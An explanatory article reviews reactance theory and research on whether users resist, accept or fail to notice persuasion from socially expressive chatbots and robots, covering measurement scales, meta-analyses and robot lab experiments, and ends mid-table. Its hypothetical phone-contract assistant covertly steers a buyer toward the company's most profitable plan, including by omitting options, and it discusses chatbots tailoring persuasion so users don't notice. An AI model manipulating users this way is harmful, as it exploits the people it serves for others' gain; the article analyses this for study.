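# Whether users resist or miss influence from socially expressive AI assistants

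## What it means to resist, accept or miss an assistant's influence

Reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is under threat. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966 to explain why people who feel pressured often resist, for example by refusing a request they would otherwise have granted. Most research since then concerns messages from other people, such as health campaigns. A smaller and newer body of research covers reactance to robots and chatbots, especially those with social cues. A social cue is any feature that makes a machine seem like a social partner, such as a face, a voice, a name, praise, humour or politeness.

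Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant to help her choose between three phone contracts, and the company behind the assistant earns most from the middle one. One version of the assistant tells her that she must take the middle plan and that it has already put the plan in her basket. Another greets her by name, compliments her on comparing before buying, and says it would lean towards the middle plan, though the choice is of course hers. Both recommend the same plan, and the company's interest is the same. The first will probably annoy her, but her reaction to the second is harder to predict. She might take the plan because the advice is good or because she likes the assistant. She might see the message as a sales pitch and ignore it. She might also take the plan and believe she chose it on her own.

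### Brehm's theory, step by step

*Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes four components of Brehm's theory. The first is a freedom, meaning a belief that one can act, feel or think in a certain way. The person has to know that the freedom exists and believe that she can use it. The phone buyer, for example, believes that she can take any of the three contracts, or none. The second component is a threat, which is anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise. Most attempts at social influence are threats to some degree, and controlling language (wording that commands or leaves no choice, like "you must") is a clear example. The threat arouses the third component, reactance, which researchers usually measure as anger plus negative thoughts about the message. The fourth is restoration, in which reactance drives the person to regain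 the freedom.

The phone buyer can restore her freedom directly, by refusing the plan or choosing a different one out of spite. Psychologists call the second response a boomerang effect. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, give the example of underage college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also restore their freedom indirectly, by coming to like the forbidden option more, watching others enjoy it, or disparaging the source of the threat. The phone buyer might decide that the assistant is a pushy sales bot and distrust whatever it tells her next. The University of Hamburg's *When communication meets reactance* describes a German experiment in which appeals to readers to change their own behaviour for the climate led them to think less of the expertise, integrity and benevolence of the scientists and activists behind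 the appeals.

The reactance a threat arouses depends on how important the freedom is, how severe the threat is, and how strongly the person senses an intent to persuade. Rosenberg and colleagues add that even a kindness can threaten a freedom if the recipient feels pressure to return the favour, which matters for friendly machines.

An early test of the theory used almost the same contrast between command and suggestion as the phone example. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, recruited 99 women studying at Duke University and analysed the answers of 90. Each woman gave her opinion on 15 issues. She then learned that she would write short essays on five of them, and that a student in another room would have the final say on which side they would both argue. A note arrived, supposedly from that student. For some women it read "I'd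 prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you"; for others, "I've decided we will both agree with this". (The notes had "disagree" for women who disagreed with the statement.)

Each woman was assigned the side she already favoured. Even so, the women who got the command, and who expected the other student to decide the remaining four essays as well, moved away from their own opinion by an average of 4.17 points on a 31-point scale. Those who got the suggestion moved an average of 1.37 points further towards theirs. A third group got the command but expected to choose freely on the later essays. Their opinions barely moved, and they did not differ significantly from the suggestion group. The bossy wording alone therefore had little effect, and most of the shift seems to have come from expecting more orders. People consult assistants repeatedly, so a single rude message may be a poor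 model of the reactions an assistant can provoke.

The women's ratings of the bossy stranger's likability and competence hardly differed between the groups, which suggests that reactance can occur independently of dislike. Making an assistant more likable may therefore not be enough to prevent reactance.

Outright reversals of opinion are fairly unusual because, according to Sensenig and Brehm, the message may contain good information, the source may seem expert, or the person may not care much about the issue. In such cases reactance only makes the message less persuasive. Someone can therefore feel reactance and still do what was asked, so compliance alone is weak evidence about what a user felt.

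### Static and interactive cues

The friendly phone assistant has two kinds of social cue. Its name is static, like a portrait, because it stays the same whatever the user does. Its compliment on comparing before buying is interactive, because it responds to something she has just done. Mimicry is also interactive, such as when a robot copies a person's head movements or a chatbot adopts a user's vocabulary. Whether a cue is static or interactive depends more on its timing than on its content. "Great question!" is practically static if it follows every question, but it carries some information about a question if it follows only one in ten.

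Both fixed and interactive cues can raise social agency, the degree to which people perceive a machine as a social actor. Interactive cues, unlike a fixed portrait, can also reward one step and not another. If the assistant praises the buyer whenever she looks at the middle plan and responds flatly when she looks at the cheap one, the praise steers her. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, cite robot studies in which well-timed smiles and frowns made a robot more persuasive. A chatbot can have this effect without a face. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) lists conversational responsiveness, social language and apparent empathy among the cues that lead users to apply habits they normally reserve for people.

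Both kinds of cue differ from gentle wording. For example, "You absolutely have to get this one, you'll love it!" is both warm and controlling.

### Noticing, feeling pushed and going along

What happens to the phone buyer depends first on whether she notices that the assistant is steering her. If she notices, she may resist or go along. She may go along because the advice is sound, because she doesn't care enough about phone contracts to argue, or because she has given up. Rosenberg and colleagues write that people who try to regain a freedom and fail may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead, a state close to what psychologists call learned helplessness. In a company's data, a user who declines the same upgrade nine times, then gives up and accepts it, looks just like a user who came to want it.

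If she does not notice the steering, it may still fail, perhaps because she had settled on the cheapest plan before she started. But it may also work. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that conversational AI can steer consumers' decisions without consumers reliably noticing.

Brehm's theory implies that reactance will not protect the buyer in that last case, because reactance starts from a perceived threat and she perceives none. Reactance also fails to start when she doesn't know an option exists, so an omission can narrow her choice more than a command does and provoke no resistance. Suppose the shop sells five contracts and the assistant mentions three. The buyer does not know about the other two, so she does not believe she is free to choose them, and Reynolds-Tylus states that threats to a freedom people do not perceive will not arouse reactance.

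A user can also notice influence without feeling pushed. Detection means noticing that an influence attempt took place and, in stricter tests, saying what it favoured. A freedom threat is the perception that a message is meant to limit one's choice. The buyer may see that the assistant is steering her towards the middle plan and still feel entirely free to ignore it. A calm user may therefore have missed the influence, or noticed it and not minded.

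*Nonconscious relationship reactance* (2006) reports two experiments that complicate the claim that unnoticed influence cannot provoke reactance. Participants saw the name of someone close to them whom they regarded as controlling and who wanted them to pursue a particular goal. The name appeared too briefly for them to be aware of it, yet they unintentionally pursued the opposite goal. In the second experiment, only people with a strong general tendency towards reactance did this, while the others adopted the goal. This suggests that opposition can occur without awareness of its cause. However, these participants had already learned from experience to see the person as controlling. A user has no such history with a new chatbot, but might with one that has repeatedly pressured them for a year. Many priming findings from that period have also failed to replicate. A safer claim is that influence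 a user never perceives should not produce the anger and counterarguing that researchers count as reactance.

### What the theories predict about social cues

Brehm's theory does not establish how a face or a warm tone will affect whether users resist, accept or miss an assistant's influence. Several other relevant theories make conflicting predictions.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people respond to computers and other media much as they respond to people, a claim known as the media equation. The experiments behind it form a research programme called Computers Are Social Actors. Nass and colleagues found, for example, that people apply politeness norms to computers, rating a computer more kindly when it asks for the rating itself. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called such behaviour mindless, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that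 it appeared even in users who denied that computers deserve social treatment. If the media equation holds for persuasion, an order from a machine should arouse reactance much as an order from a person does.

Social agency theory, which comes from research on multimedia teaching, holds that the more social cues a machine displays, the more social the interaction becomes. People warm to a friendly partner, but they also resent a bossy partner more than a sign that gives orders, because a partner seems to want something from them. Robot experiments support both effects. In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), richer cues went with higher reactance, while in *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, a type of face that people tend to trust evoked less reactance.

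A theory that fits both results is of little use unless it predicts when each will occur. One plausible prediction is that social cues amplify the effect of the wording. An expressive face should then make a command feel pushier than the same command in plain text, and make a gentle suggestion more likable. An experiment that varied cues and controlling language independently and found this pattern would support the theory. If users reacted identically to plain text and to an expressive robot, whatever the wording, that would count heavily against it. Even then, its defenders could respond that people do not transfer all their social habits to computers, as *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) points out. They could also note that today's chatbots remember and adapt, while the original experiments, according to *The User-In-Context Framework*, mostly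 used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules.

Politeness theory gives a more direct reason to expect less reactance. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who developed it from the late 1970s, held that people want to be free from imposition and to be approved of. A request intrudes on that freedom. Speakers soften the intrusion with hedges and explicit ways out, and they show approval with praise and signs of common ground. The phrase "If it's all right with you", used in the 1968 experiment, softens a request by offering a way out. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly advise people who write health messages to use words like "perhaps", make suggestions politely and indirectly, and end by reminding readers that the choice is theirs.

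Research on similarity and liking supports the same conclusion. Sources with expertise or authority are more likely to seem threatening, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, and sources who resemble the audience, such as peers, can reduce reactance. A chatbot that sounds like a friend should therefore meet less resistance than one that sounds like a doctor. However, reminding people that they are free to choose can have no effect, or even backfire, when the message is already gentle, so ending every mild suggestion with "totally up to you" may do little to reduce resistance.

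To test the politeness prediction, a researcher would keep the request the same and vary only how politely the assistant makes it. Users who get the polite version should report a smaller threat to their freedom, and an equal or larger one would count against the theory. But adding "if it's all right with you" makes an assistant seem more social and also removes a command, so comparing a polite assistant with a bossy one cannot show which change mattered. Adding praise or a name while keeping the command would better isolate the social change. Even a clear drop in reactance would not show whether users had weighed the suggestion freely or had failed to notice that it was steering them.

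In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. A phone buyer who takes a seller's compliment as kindness will find it pleasant, but if she thinks it is meant to make her easier to persuade, she will treat it as evidence about the seller. On this model, whether she resists depends on whether she sees the compliment as a tactic.

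Suspicion of a persuader's motives overlaps with reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom is threatened, because a perceived intent to persuade strengthens both. But either can occur without the other. Someone whose sister orders him to wear a seatbelt may bristle even though he suspects no hidden motive. A charming salesman who leaves every option open may arouse suspicion without threatening anyone's freedom, and socially expressive assistants are closer to this case.

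Whether people become suspicious also depends on who they are. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The two groups judged brands alike when an advertisement's manipulative intent was obvious and when there was no sign of it. When the intent was noticeable but not obvious, people focused on losses were more critical, though people focused on gains reacted similarly if they had been made suspicious beforehand. A friendly assistant's commercial aim is probably also noticeable but not obvious.

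Recognising a tactic does not guarantee that a user will resist it, however. Isaac and Grayson (2017) showed in *Beyond Skepticism* that when a persuader uses a credible tactic, thinking about persuasion can make consumers judge the persuader and the offer more favourably. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes a possible "recognition-behaviour gap", in which recognising AI influence is not enough to guard against it. So the model also needs to require that the user objects to the tactic.

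Telling users what a chatbot is trying to persuade them of should increase their persuasion knowledge and make them less persuaded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports both effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), however, an explicit "Sponsored" label combined with a warning about promoted products lowered persuasion only slightly. If users correctly named what the chatbot favoured, thought the tactic unfair, and still shifted as far as users who noticed nothing, that would be the strongest evidence that recognising influence doesn't help users resist it.

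Friestad and Wright had human persuaders in mind. In most older robot studies, a researcher scripted the machine's behaviour or controlled it by hand, and so could change one cue at a time. A generative agent generates its own words, and Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel built their Knowledge-based Persuasion Model around this difference. They argue that researchers cannot directly set what such an agent does, but can change the information it draws on through its prompt, its training or the documents it can look up.

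Their model has three stages. The first is the agent's knowledge about itself (its role and personality), the user, and the context, including the topic. This knowledge shapes the second stage, the agent's persuasive behaviour, which covers the content and delivery of its messages. The behaviour then shapes the user's attitudes towards the agent and its message, and these together determine how far the user's feelings, beliefs or actions change. In the phone example, an agent that knows the buyer travels often can praise the middle plan's roaming terms, and an agent that lacks the contract details may invent them. The model treats the agent's appearance as surrounding context, along with the task and the user's traits, so static cues are mostly outside the three stages, while interactive cues are part of the second.

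The model has no separate stage for freedom threat or detection. Friestad and Wright focused mainly on how persuasion knowledge helps the target cope. Vonschallen and colleagues treat it as part of the knowledge an agent can use to choose a strategy, and they treat the user's "persuasion literacy" as one background trait among many. The model is therefore better suited to explaining how an agent persuades than whether users mind or notice.

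*Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, 2026) reports a first experiment, with 113 participants, that partly supported the model. Knowledge about the user and the context made a chatbot more persuasive through its effect on users' attitudes, while personality instructions had no significant effect. The second result is limited evidence so far, because the sample was small and the instructions may have been too weak. The experimenters also told the chatbot to use what it knew about participants only implicitly, to avoid seeming intrusive. A participant who changed her mind may have found the advice helpful, or may never have realised that the chatbot had tailored it to her.

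The experiment did not test the middle stage, the agent's persuasive behaviour, because no reliable measure of it exists. The strongest support for the model would come from a larger study showing that extra knowledge changes what the agent writes, and that those changes improve users' attitudes and alter their choices. If choices changed but attitudes to the agent and its message did not, the model would be missing one of the ways the agent influences users.

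## How resistance is measured, and what a low score can mean

Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly, so for almost forty years researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. If people did the opposite of what a message asked, or thought worse of its source, researchers concluded that they had felt reactance. As Reynolds-Tylus points out, researchers came to blame reactance too often when a message failed, although messages also fail because they are dull or wrong. This approach also missed people who felt reactance but complied anyway.

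### The intertwined model

In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen tried to measure reactance itself. They compared four ideas of what it might consist of: only anger; only arguing back in one's head; both, each with its own effect on persuasion; or both, so entangled that nobody can separate their effects. In the last case, researchers should treat anger and arguing back as two signs of one underlying state.

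The researchers ran one experiment on flossing and another on student drinking, and in each they gave some participants a more threatening message than others. The intertwined model, which treats reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts, fitted the data best both times, and the two parts contributed about equally. The combined score fully mediated the effect of the threat on attitudes and intentions, meaning that the researchers could detect no further effect of the threat once they took the score into account. Most later tests have favoured the same model, although *Neural Bases of Psychological Reactance* cites a few studies that treated reactance as purely anger or found it to be mostly negative thoughts.

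Researchers measure anger by asking participants how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). They measure negative thoughts by asking participants to write down whatever went through their minds as they read. In the 2005 experiments, trained assistants divided these notes into single thoughts and discarded any that expressed feelings or were unrelated to the message. They sorted the rest into supportive, neutral and negative, and counted the negative ones.

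Since 2007 many researchers have had participants, rather than outsiders, classify the thoughts they write down, because an outsider can't tell whether "Is this claim true?" is an objection or a simple question. Other studies use ratings and don't have participants write their thoughts down. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, asked them to rate how unfavourable, negative or bad their thoughts had been. The protocol of a related trial, *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*, gives the large sample as the reason for using ratings. All three methods performed about equally well when researchers compared them among 540 people.

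Researchers measure freedom threat separately, using four statements about whether the message threatened readers' freedom to choose or tried to decide for them, manipulate them or pressure them. They keep this scale separate because a message can annoy people for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as bad grammar or an ugly font. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* reports that poor arguments and personal insults also produce anger and negative thoughts together. So if a chatbot's users score high on reactance but low on threat, the chatbot may be giving bad advice.

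In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested the theory's claim that threat comes before reactance in an experiment with 955 people. This order clearly did better than the logical alternatives. However, the participants were responding to requests for advice, and people who receive advice may react differently.

### A passing state and a lasting trait

These scales measure a state, a reaction to a particular message at a particular moment. Trait reactance is a lasting tendency to see one's freedom as threatened and to resist. The usual measure is the 14-item Hong Psychological Reactance Scale. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* quotes one of its items, "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me".

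Trait reactance can affect state reactance. *Don’t Tread on Me* describes an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory, rather than voluntary, aroused more reactance only among people who scored high on the trait. The same chapter reports doubts about the trait scales, which explain little and may mostly measure emotion. Even a perfect trait scale would not show how a user had reacted to an assistant, though it could help explain why two users reacted differently to the same one.

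### Two respondents, line by line

Suppose Ruth has just used the phone-contract assistant that ordered her to take the middle plan, and Omar has used the one that complimented him and gently recommended the same plan. Both rate the threat statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), rate their anger from 0 to 4, and write down their thoughts.

| Item | Ruth | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
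| Threat: threatened my freedom to choose | 4 | 1 |
| Threat: tried to make a decision for me | 5 | 1 |
| Threat: tried to manipulate me | 3 | 2 |
| Threat: tried to pressure me | 5 | 1 |
| Average freedom threat | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Angry | 1 | 0 |
| Irritated | 3 | 0 |
| Annoyed | 4 | 1 |
| Aggravated | 2 | 0 |
| Average anger | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Number of negative thoughts | 2 | 0 |

Of the five things Ruth wrote, "Who said I wanted that one?" and "It only says this to make money" count as negative, and "The middle plan does have more data" counts as supportive. The other two don't count, because "This is infuriating" is a feeling and "I need to charge my phone" is irrelevant. Omar wrote "Sounds sensible", which is supportive, and "Does it cover roaming?", which he marked as neutral.

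Ruth's anger of 2.5 is an average rating and her 2 negative thoughts are a count, so it makes little sense to average them directly. Researchers commonly standardise each score first, expressing it as a distance from the average participant. *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, an experiment on humorous messages, did this with two sets of ratings before averaging them. Suppose participants in the phone study average 1 on both measures, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 1. Ruth is then 1.5 standard deviations above average on anger and 1 above on negative thoughts, which gives her a reactance score of 1.25. Omar is 0.75 below average on anger and 1 below on negative thoughts, so his score is about −0.88.

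Omar's score only means he reacted less than the others in his study. If most of them had used an even gentler assistant, the same answers could have put him above average.

His low score also has at least three possible explanations. He may have seen that the assistant favoured the middle plan and felt free to ignore its advice. He may have approved of the advice, perhaps because he already wanted that plan. Or he may not have noticed that the assistant was steering him. He could give the same answers in all three cases, but he missed the influence only in the third.

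People seem to score lower on resistance when they already approve of what a message urges. In an experiment reported in *Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* (2019), frequent meat eaters watched a video urging them to eat less meat, and those who already intended to cut down reported less reactance. To tell Omar's three cases apart, a researcher would have to ask him which plan he had wanted beforehand and which he thought the assistant favoured.

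### How much persuasion reactance costs

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, cover reactance to messages that people wrote. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with a total of 10,658 participants. Its results broadly matched the theory. Threatening language was associated with a stronger sense of threat, threat with more reactance, and reactance with less persuasion. In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova (2026) describes the link between threat and reactance as strong and the link between reactance and persuasion as fairly weak.

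The results varied widely between experiments, and messages with more threatening features didn't reliably provoke stronger reactions. Many of the experiments combined several features, such as commands and exclamation marks, so it is hard to tell which ones caused the reactions.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports these links as correlations, based on 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Forceful language had a correlation of .21 with anger and .17 with negative thoughts. The correlation with persuasion was −.23 for anger and −.18 for negative thoughts.

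These are small correlations. Squaring them shows that anger accounts for about 5% of the differences in persuasion between people, and negative thoughts for about 3%. If a large group were divided into a calmer half and an angrier half, a correlation of −.23 would mean that about 57 of every 100 people in the calmer half were more persuaded than the group's typical member, compared with 43 of every 100 in the angrier half.

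By a rough calculation, a persuader who avoids reactance could move an average reader from the 50th percentile of persuasion to the 54th. A correlation of .21 means that forceful wording raises anger by about 0.43 standard deviations compared with gentle wording. If each standard deviation of anger lowers persuasion by 0.23 standard deviations, gentle wording increases persuasion by about 0.1 standard deviations by reducing anger.

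Removing anger entirely would increase persuasion more. In *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, anger averaged 2.78 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.57. Lowering everyone's anger to 1, the lowest possible rating, would increase persuasion by about 0.26 standard deviations and move the average reader to roughly the 60th percentile. Removing both anger and negative thoughts would increase persuasion by less than the sum of their separate effects, because the effects overlap.

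Both estimates assume that anger causes all of the lost persuasion, but it probably causes only part of it, since people who dislike the advice from the start are likely to be both angrier and harder to persuade. In another experiment, 618 New Yorkers saw messages from the city's 2012 campaign against sugary drinks. The messages improved attitudes overall, and the researchers estimated that the effect would have been 17% larger without reactance, which is also a modest gain. They also reduced support for restrictions on sugary drinks, for reasons other than reactance.

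Given these figures, if an assistant's warm tone raised persuasion by half a standard deviation, reduced anger would be unlikely to explain most of the increase. Users might instead have liked the assistant more, trusted it more, or failed to notice that it was trying to persuade them.

People may react more strongly to an assistant they use every day than to a single health message. *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's summary of the second meta-analysis, reports that resistance is stronger when messages target habitual behaviour. An assistant that gives orders about lunch may therefore provoke more resistance than one that gives orders about a phone contract.

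### Problems with the scales

Participants answer these questions afterward, when brief irritation may have faded or they may be unwilling to admit it. They may also guess what the study is about and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. For example, someone who has just read a string of commands can easily guess why a researcher is asking about pressure. With a friendly assistant, the bias may instead lower reported irritation. If people are as polite to chatbots as Nass and colleagues found them to be to computers, they may understate their annoyance when the chatbot itself asks about it.

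The threat scale has a more serious problem for research on unnoticed influence. One of its four statements, that the message "tried to manipulate me", concerns the persuader's intentions, whereas the other three are mainly about pressure on the user's choice. Suppose a user recognizes a chatbot's flattery as manipulation and finds it funny. She might give that statement a 5 and the others a 1, for an average of 2. Her score would suggest a mild threat, although she noticed the manipulation and felt no threat.

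A user who didn't notice the chatbot manipulating him would give all four statements a 1, so the most successful manipulation gets the same score as none. Asking about manipulation may also make participants suspicious of a conversation they had thought harmless, which could affect their later answers or choices. Researchers could reduce both problems by reporting the manipulation item separately and asking it last.

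Counting negative thoughts has a different problem, because the count depends partly on how much people write. Someone who types only "Absolutely not" is counted as having one negative thought, while a mildly doubtful person who enjoys writing might list four. Standardising the count puts it on the same scale as anger but does not remove this difference.

A combined score can also make it unclear which of its parts changed. *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats that change their own settings, reports anger and negative thoughts separately. When people received an opaque justification for a change, anger averaged 1.77 and negative thoughts 2.83. With a transparent justification, the averages were 1.49 and 2.44. People seem to criticise a thermostat more readily than they get angry at it. If anger towards assistants is already similarly low, a friendlier tone can hardly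 reduce it further. An experiment may then find no effect on anger even if the tone matters.

### Other ways to detect resistance

Brehm defined reactance as a motivation, but researchers usually measure it through anger and negative thoughts. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, note that this has raised doubts about whether these measures capture a motivation at all. The ten-item Salzburg State Reactance Scale comes closer because it also includes items on the urge to fight back. *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* adapted it for advertisements, with items such as "I wanted to do the opposite of what the ad suggested". The scale is still a self-report, so it has most of the problems described above.

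The most obvious alternative to a questionnaire is to record behaviour, such as whether people refuse, choose the opposite, or look for information that would help them disobey. This shows whether resistance had any consequences, which a questionnaire cannot. But people refuse for many reasons, and Ruth might reject the middle plan because it is expensive. *Mapping & Measuring*, from a research group at LMU Munich, describes two new measures of reactance in people's thoughts and writing. Such measures could be useful for chatbots, whose users leave a written record of what they said at each step.

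Bodily measures can track a reaction while it happens, and they don't depend on memory or candour. So far they have not replaced questionnaires. *Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* recorded heart rate and sweating in 56 people. Controlling language increased the anger and threat they reported, and their heart rates were about 1.3 beats a minute higher during the messages than at rest. But this rise in heart rate did not differ significantly between controlling and gentle wording, and the researchers found no clear relationship between bodily arousal and reported reactance. Attitudes to eating less meat did not change in either group, including the one that reported more reactance.

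Brain scans have given somewhat clearer results. In *Neural Bases of Psychological Reactance*, 37 people with unhealthy diets read health messages in a scanner. They reported more anger and counterarguing after commands than after suggestions, and commands also produced more activity in several brain areas, including the anterior insula. Suggestions engaged an area that the researchers link to reward and to thinking about oneself. These areas are active in many other mental states, so a scan alone cannot identify reactance. A scan with no sign of reactance also could not show whether the person had noticed an influence.

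A second choice after debriefing tests more directly for the last of Omar's three cases. The researcher tells Omar that the assistant was instructed to sell the middle plan, explains how it tried to do so, and lets him choose again. If he switches to the cheap plan, his first choice probably depended on something he didn't know. If he keeps the middle plan, he may really want it, or he may not want to admit that a chatbot influenced him. Switching is ambiguous too, because the disclosure could provoke reactance and make him reject a plan that suits him. A comparison group that chooses again without the disclosure would at least show how many people change their minds anyway.

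## Laboratory experiments on reactance to persuasive robots

Much of the evidence on reactance to robots comes from Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. In an early experiment there, Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010), in *The Dominant Robot*, asked participants to program a washing machine while a robot gave them advice. Some of the advice was much more threatening than the rest, and some participants had a robot whose goal conflicted with their own. The more threatening advice caused more reactance, and participants were angriest when the robot was threatening and its goal conflicted with theirs.

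The more threatening advice also led people to make more attempts to restore their freedom, and reactance accounted for part of that link. Reactance to a robot can therefore affect what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire. But everyone in this experiment dealt with a robot, so it did not test whether the same words would have annoyed people less on a screen.

In an online experiment published in 2011, participants read advice about saving energy with a washing machine. Some saw only the text, some saw it beside a still picture of a robot, and some beside a short film of the same robot. Participants who saw the picture or the film showed more reactance than those who saw only the text. Controlling language also raised reactance, as it does in messages from people.

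The result fits what the researchers had predicted from social agency theory, but the test was coarse. A film should convey more social agency than a photograph, yet the difference they reported was between having a robot and having none. Some participants may have wondered why a robot was advising them on laundry. Including a photograph of a person or of the washing machine for comparison would have helped rule that out.

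### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

Aimi Ghazali, Jaap Ham and colleagues later moved the research into a laboratory game. In 2017 they varied wording and social cues separately. Players received advice meant to change their choices, phrased in more or less controlling language. The advice came as text without a robot, from a robot with elementary social cues, or from a robot with advanced ones. Social cues reduced the reactance that controlling language provoked.

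The idea that social cues amplify the effect of wording predicts the opposite result. Perhaps nothing softens an order given only in text, while players can hear a robot's order as friendly or even funny.

*The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise* (2017), a companion paper that appears to use the same design, covers what players thought of their advisers. Players picked the robot with the most social cues as the most expert but the text adviser as the most trusted. They also found an agent more human-like when it used gentle wording.

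*Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, a later paper by Ghazali and colleagues, cites one of the group's earlier experiments as showing that forceful language from a robot produced more compliance and less reactance. This single result is weak evidence that people mind a robot's orders less than its suggestions, because it contradicts both washing-machine experiments and the pooled research on written messages.

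Two papers from 2018 also examined how the number of social cues a robot shows affects reactance. Both compared a text or other non-robotic adviser with two versions of a robot. The minimal version had a human-like face, spoke and blinked. The enhanced version also moved its head, changed its facial expression and spoke with emotion in its voice. In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance*, the enhanced robot provoked more reactance, especially among participants who felt involved in the task. In *Poker Face Influence*, the minimal robot provoked the least reactance of the three advisers.

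These two papers may report the same experiment. They come from the same university and year, and have the same three kinds of adviser and the same two outcomes, reactance and compliance. One focuses on involvement and the other on gender, so the team may have divided one set of data, but it could equally have run two similar studies. It is unclear from the abstracts whether the participants were the same people, so it is safer to count the papers as one finding than to treat the second as a replication of the first.

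Even counted as one finding, the 2018 results conflict with the earlier work in two ways. More social cues reduced reactance to commands in 2017 but increased reactance in 2018. A minimal robot also provoked less reactance than text in 2018, whereas a picture of a robot provoked more than text in 2011.

The result on involvement makes more sense, because Brehm's theory links reactance to the importance of the freedom at stake. It also suggests that games may understate reactions to an assistant that advises people about their money or health. *Poker Face Influence* reports that compliance differed by participants' gender rather than by adviser, with women following the advice more than men did.

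### Friendly and unfriendly faces

In the experiment on robot faces, 72 participants chose ingredients for an alien's drink. They made ten choices, each with one correct answer. SociBot, a robot with an animated face projected onto its head, advised them while an experimenter controlled it from another room. For half the participants its eyebrows and lips turned up, and for the other half they turned down. Earlier research had found that people tend to trust the first kind of face and distrust the second.

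Each choice cost one credit, or two if the participant asked the robot for help, and a correct answer won four. Participants learned which answers were correct only after the game. The robot used controlling language, such as "Definitely, choose honey!", with every participant.

Reactance averaged 1.07 with the friendly face and 1.91 with the unfriendly one, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations (SD = 0.72 in each group). In studies of written messages, forceful wording typically raises anger by about 0.43 standard deviations. It would be surprising if a robot's facial expression mattered more than whether it gave orders, so the score may reflect something besides reactance.

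The reactance was mostly anger. The unfriendly face raised anger by 1.46 points on a five-point scale, while negative thoughts did not differ significantly between the two faces. Ghazali and colleagues acknowledge that the downturned face resembles an angry one, and participants also found it much less attractive. They may have been annoyed at looking at a scowling face for half an hour. The experiment did not measure whether participants felt their freedom was threatened, so it cannot distinguish those who felt pushed from those who disliked the robot's expression.

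Software also counted angry expressions on the participants' faces. The researchers dropped this count because including it made their measure of reactance less consistent. Apparently, people who reported anger did not always look angry.

In the statistical analysis, liking fully mediated the effect of the face on reactance, and the researchers concluded that making robots more likeable is a general way to reduce reactance. But participants rated how much they liked the robot after the game, when anyone it had annoyed would probably have rated it less warm, friendly and sincere. Low liking may be a result of annoyance, or another sign of it, rather than its cause. In Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, a bossy stranger provoked resistance without becoming noticeably less likeable.

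Participants also asked the robot for help more often when it had the friendly face, on an average of 5.31 of the ten choices compared with 4.25 for the unfriendly face, though this difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Participants with higher reactance rated the robot as much less trustworthy (a correlation of −.74), but they asked for its help about as often as everyone else (−.02).

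Asking for help is not quite compliance, though, because participants decided whether to ask before they heard the robot's answer. They also paid for the answer, and people who buy advice have less reason to feel that it is being imposed on them. The experimenter had told them that the robot was on their team and that trusting it was up to them, much like the reminders of free choice in health messages. These conditions make the strong reaction to the scowl more striking, but the experiment is a poor model of an assistant that interrupts with unrequested advice.

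The figures do not support the paper's further conclusion that people feel less reactance towards a robot of their own gender. The combined scores were 1.47 for same-gender robots and 1.52 for opposite-gender robots, a difference far from significant. Participants had fewer negative thoughts about a same-gender robot (0.31 on average, against 0.69) but reported slightly more anger at it (2.64 against 2.33), although the difference in anger could easily be due to chance. Exploratory analyses in *Poker Face Influence* seem to link lower reactance to robots of the opposite gender instead. These results give designers no good reason to match an assistant's gender to its user's.

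### Mimicry and praise

In 2019 the group turned to interactive cues. *Assessing the effect of persuasive robots interactive social cues* reports an experiment in which 21 people each met three robots. The control robot praised them at random moments. The second copied their head movements. The third also copied their head movements, and praised them only after they followed its advice.

Reactance fell as the robots became more interactive. Separating anger from negative thoughts changes the picture.

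| Robot | Anger | Negative thoughts | Reactance (average of the two) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise at random moments | 2.57 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Copied head movements | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
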